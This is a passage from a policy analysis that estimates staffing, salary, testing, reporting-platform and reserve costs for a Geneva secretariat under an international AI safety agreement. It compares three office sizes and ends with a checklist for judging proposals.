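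The four people have 214 spare days between them for illness, vacancies and emergencies. Losing one colleague for a year would use up all of those days.

### What AI specialists cost

The mercury treaty's recent budget shows what secretariat staff cost in Geneva. The Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/21* (2025) budgets about $5.4 million over two years for 11 core posts, or roughly $246,000 per post each year. It also lets the head of the secretariat draw up to $541,749 more if salaries rise faster than expected, which would bring the average to about $271,000. *Proposed Workplan and Budget for the financial period 2026–2027* (2025), from the Meeting of the Parties to the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products, proposes a similar average of $257,000, based on $3.86 million over two years for the equivalent of seven and a half full-time posts.

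Public bodies pay AI specialists less than that. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests 34 new posts there, with salaries of $143,913 or $169,279 for scientists and engineers and $77,771 for support staff. Benefits add about 37 per cent, so a senior scientist costs about $232,000 a year, or $1,050 a working day. In London, the AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Misuse Red Team* offers £65,000 to £145,000. At £145,000, almost half the pay is a "technical allowance" on top of the normal civil service salary, and the employer also contributes about £21,600 to the pension.

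A Geneva secretariat could therefore probably match what governments pay these specialists, though not what companies pay. The host's pay grades may cause more trouble than the total budget. If the grades don't permit something like the British allowance, the secretariat would have to hire specialists at a more senior grade or borrow them.

Recruitment also takes time. NIST deducts a quarter of the new posts' first-year salaries from its request because it does not expect to fill them all immediately. With the same shortfall in staff time, each of the three secretariats would have slightly too little for its planned work, so they should take on tasks as staff arrive.

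### What testing costs

Salaries are a small part of what it costs to test AI models. NIST wants about $16 million for its 34 posts, but less than a third of that is for pay and benefits. Most of the rest is for research contracts, equipment and other services. Of the total, $11 million is for rapid testing, which would raise the number of reports published on advanced models in 2027 from four to eight. If the money achieved nothing else, each additional report would cost $2.75 million. Paying a senior scientist to read a company's own evaluations for 30 days would cost about $32,000.

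The request would give CAISI as a whole $27 million a year, up from $11 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the figure as $28 million. Congress had not yet settled the budget in June. IFP, an American think tank, estimated from CAISI's list of tasks that even a minimal version of the center needs $26 million. Jay Obernolte, a member of Congress who has sponsored a bill on CAISI, put the figure close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

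Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and plans to give it £60 million a year until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). DSIT reported in its latest accounts that the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 models. Even the fifteen-person secretariat would cost less than a tenth as much as the institute, so it could not work as a smaller national institute and would have to use the existing institutes' results.

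### What a secure reporting platform costs

The European Union has just bought a large reporting platform. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs the website, where manufacturers report serious incidents and weaknesses that attackers are already exploiting. ENISA's *Implementation of the Single Reporting Platform* (2025) estimated the cost at €11 million over four years, or €2.75 million a year. The winning consortium's contract was for the same total, according to Chronicle.lu's *Uni Systems Consortium Chosen to Develop EU Cybersecurity Reporting System*. ENISA received earmarked money for the project on top of its regular budget, which was €26.9 million in 2025, according to GIT Sicherheit (2025).

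An agreement with 40 reporting governments needs a much smaller system than one for every manufacturer selling digital products in Europe. The tobacco protocol's proposed budget implies about $75,000 a year for a temporary system for governments to share information. The AI platform would hold more dangerous secrets, so $75,000 to $300,000 a year is a reasonable guess. The upper figure allows for independent security tests.

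### Covering nights and weekends

Staffing one desk day and night takes about 5.5 people. The desk needs cover for 8,760 hours a year, and half an hour's handover at each of three daily shifts adds about 548 hours, making 9,308. A person who works 220 eight-hour days a year supplies 1,760 hours, or 1,696 if they are ill for 8 of those days. Without handovers and illness, five people would be enough. With them, even the fifteen-person office, which has five duty officers, has to find half a post from its other staff.

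At $245,000 a post, the desk would cost about $1.35 million a year, or $56,000 for each of the 24 urgent notices. If notices arrived evenly through the week, about 18 of them would come outside office hours, or one every three weeks. The rate suggested earlier as a sign that an agreement needs a permanent desk was one a week, which would take about 68 urgent notices a year.

Sharing the work with national institutes would be much cheaper. Two institutes in other time zones could cover the secretariat's weekday evenings and nights. If this took a quarter of one person's time at each institute, it would cost about $115,000 a year at the senior American rate. The secretariat's staff would take turns on call at weekends. An institute shouldn't handle notices about companies in its own country, so a third institute should be ready to replace either one.

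The secretariat could not simply staff an institute's desk with its own people. The UK's AI Security Institute can hire almost any nationality for technical jobs, but its non-technical staff must meet civil service nationality rules. Some security clearances also usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK. The institute would therefore have to use its existing staff, and the other governments would have to trust them.

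### Three budgets

The next table is in thousands of dollars. The office and travel costs per post are the amounts in the mercury secretariat's budget divided by its 15 posts. The lower price for a meeting day is roughly what one cost under the Biological Weapons Convention in 2017. The upper price is based on the cost of the mercury treaty's next conference, assuming it lasts five days like the last one.

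| Item | Four | Eight | Fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, $245,000–270,000 a post | 980–1,080 | 1,960–2,160 | 3,675–4,050 |
| Offices, computers and travel, $21,000 a post | 84 | 168 | 315 |
| Six meeting days, $100,000–200,000 each | 600–1,200 | 600–1,200 | 600–1,200 |
| Reporting platform | 75–300 | 75–300 | 75–300 |
| Part of a legal adviser's time | 100 | – | – |
| Night cover from two institutes | 115 | 115 | – |
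| Outside reviewers, $1,050–2,100 a day | – | 630–1,260 | 252–504 |
| Host's charge, 13% | 254–374 | 461–676 | 639–828 |
| **Yearly total** | **2,208–3,253** | **4,009–5,879** | **5,556–7,197** |
| Minimum cash reserve, 20% | 442–651 | 802–1,176 | 1,111–1,439 |

The average cost per state would be about $55,000 to $180,000 a year, depending on the version. The table excludes travel and other direct costs of training events, which donors would pay. A donor could also pay for the training officer, though temporary contracts can be restrictive. At the tobacco secretariat, which follows the World Health Organization's rules, these contracts last at most 24 months, and the person must then leave for at least 31 days before returning.

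All three offices would buy payroll, recruitment, accounting, computer support, meeting rooms and interpreting from the host. The four-person office would also buy about 30 per cent of a legal adviser's time. The tobacco protocol already shares its head, a senior lawyer and three team leaders with the main tobacco treaty, and would pay 30 per cent of each one's salary. Sharing gives a small office access to senior people, but they may be busy with the other treaty when the office needs them.

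### What each size must refuse

Four people can service the meetings, collect the reports, ask about blank entries and forward notices. They should refuse to analyse trends in the reports, review a company's evaluations or draft laws for individual governments. They would also have to turn down most requests for training, since six events a year would reach only a few governments in person.

The eight-person office can do some of each of these tasks, but it cannot staff its own night desk. It could arrange reviews of about 20 models a year and would have to refuse, or charge for, many more. If companies released 40, arranging the reviews would take another 200 days of staff time, leaving 140 to spare, and the outside reviewers' bill would double.

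Even a secretariat of fifteen people should refuse to test models itself, investigate an incident on a company's premises or decide whether a government has broken the agreement. The request for CAISI shows how quickly testing would exceed the secretariat's budget. The other two jobs need legal powers that this agreement does not provide.

### A fifth of the money arrives six months late

The United States or China could cause this alone, since each owes more than a fifth of the contributions under the Minamata Convention's scale. The effect depends on when the others pay and what the host allows. If the others pay in full on 1 January, the office has no shortage, because it starts with 80 per cent of its yearly budget and will have spent only about half the budget by July, when the missing fifth arrives. If they pay evenly through the year, the shortage reaches 10 per cent of the yearly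 budget by the end of June. The shortage is worst if the host requires the whole year's money before it signs contracts, because the office then lacks 20 per cent on the first day.

The mercury treaty keeps a reserve of 15 per cent. In the worst case, a reserve that size would leave the four-person office $110,000 to $163,000 short, which it could save by dropping about a day of meetings. The eight-person office would be $200,000 to $294,000 short and could postpone some outside reviews. The fifteen-person office would be $278,000 to $360,000 short, which is more than a year's pay for one person. It has less to postpone because salaries make up about two-thirds of its lower estimate. A 20 per cent reserve would cover the gap at every size, but only the full year's reserve suggested earlier would help much if a government never paid.

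### Two serious incidents in one week

If each incident needs one officer around the clock for three days, then two officers in office hours for two more, it takes 72 + 32 = 104 staff hours. Both incidents together take 208, but four people working 40 hours each have only 160.

If the two institutes cover 16 hours on each of the first three days, the secretariat's share falls to 112 hours. Four people could manage that if they stopped almost everything else and the institutes' staff were allowed to read the notices. If one of them were on leave at the start of the week, the team would have only eight spare hours. Even all four could not manage it during a meeting of the parties, which would take another 96 hours.

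The eight-person office has 320 hours, enough to handle both incidents and a meeting without help at night, though some of its staff would have to work night shifts. The fifteen-person office already has someone at the desk, but one person can't handle two incidents at once, so it would call in a second officer for each shift. None of the three offices could determine with much confidence whether the incidents had the same cause. The larger offices could find qualified reviewers sooner, which may be their main advantage during a crisis.

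### One government blocks every decision

Despite their deadlock in December 2025, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention still set dates for four meetings in 2026, according to the United Nations report. A government that blocked every decision under an AI agreement could stop the secretariat's budget, the appointment of its head and its list of reviewers. Existing arrangements should therefore continue until the parties agree on new ones, as the model clauses suggest for the task list. The office would then stay open on a frozen budget, which would lose about 8.5 per cent of its value over three years at 3 per cent inflation. The four-person office would lose the equivalent of a third of a post, which it could probably save on meetings. The fifteen-person office would lose about one and a quarter posts.

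Outdated rules would also affect the larger offices more. An office can forward notices using an old task list, but it needs a current definition of a covered model to choose which models to review. If the parties had last set that definition three years earlier, the eight- and fifteen-person offices might spend their time reviewing models of little importance and miss the most dangerous ones. The parties could reduce this risk by letting a two-thirds majority update technical thresholds.

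### Choosing between them

The fifteen-person office is hard to justify for this agreement. Five of the seven posts it adds to the eight-person office are for a night desk that would be idle on most nights. Four people are enough for the duties in the text if institutes share night duty. Eight would be better if governments also want someone to arrange independent reviews of what companies report. The parties could start with four posts and approve the other four in advance, to be filled when they agree on the reviews.

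### The first year

The timetable starts when the parties decide to create the four-person office. The ISU opened eight months after its parties decided to create it, so the permanent staff start in month eight.

| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The host lends an interim head. Governments name their contact points and receive bills for the first year and the first part of the reserve. |
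| 3 | The alert service starts in office hours, by telephone and encrypted e-mail. Staff test every contact point. |
| 4 | The first meeting adopts the rules of procedure, the report form and the definition of a serious incident. |
| 5–7 | The host advertises the permanent posts. Two institutes agree to cover nights, and staff test the contact points on a Sunday night. |
| 8 | The permanent staff start. The office invites bids for the reporting platform. |
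| 9 | Governments receive a reminder about their first report, and the officials who will write it take an online course. |
| 10 | The second meeting compares the actual number of notices with the assumed 24 a year and sets the next budget. |
| 12 | The first reports fall due, and the office publishes a list of who has sent one. |

The platform will not be ready in the first year. ENISA advertised its contract in February 2025, and manufacturers had to start reporting on 11 September 2026, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. If the AI secretariat also took about 19 months, it would have its platform in month 27. Governments would therefore send their first two yearly reports by encrypted e-mail, which is manageable with 40 of them.

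### A checklist for judging a proposal

1. Does the proposal list the working days for each task? If the total exceeds about 180 days a person, there is little room for illness or a vacancy.
2. Who answers the telephone at three o'clock on a Sunday morning, and who replaces them if the notice concerns their own country?
3. Is the staff budget below about $245,000 a post in Geneva? It may have left out benefits, or it may rely on junior staff or unpaid secondments.
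4. Does the total include the host's charge, interpreters and the reporting platform?
5. Is the cash reserve at least as large as the biggest payer's share?
6. Can the host's pay grades attract a specialist who could earn £145,000 at a national institute?
7. Does "evaluation" mean reading a company's tests or running new ones? The second may cost nearly a hundred times as much.
8. Which requests must the office refuse, and do the parties say so in writing?
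9. What would stop if the parties made no decisions for three years?
10. How will governments send notices before the platform is ready?
11. Which published figure would show that the office needs another post, and who has to propose it?
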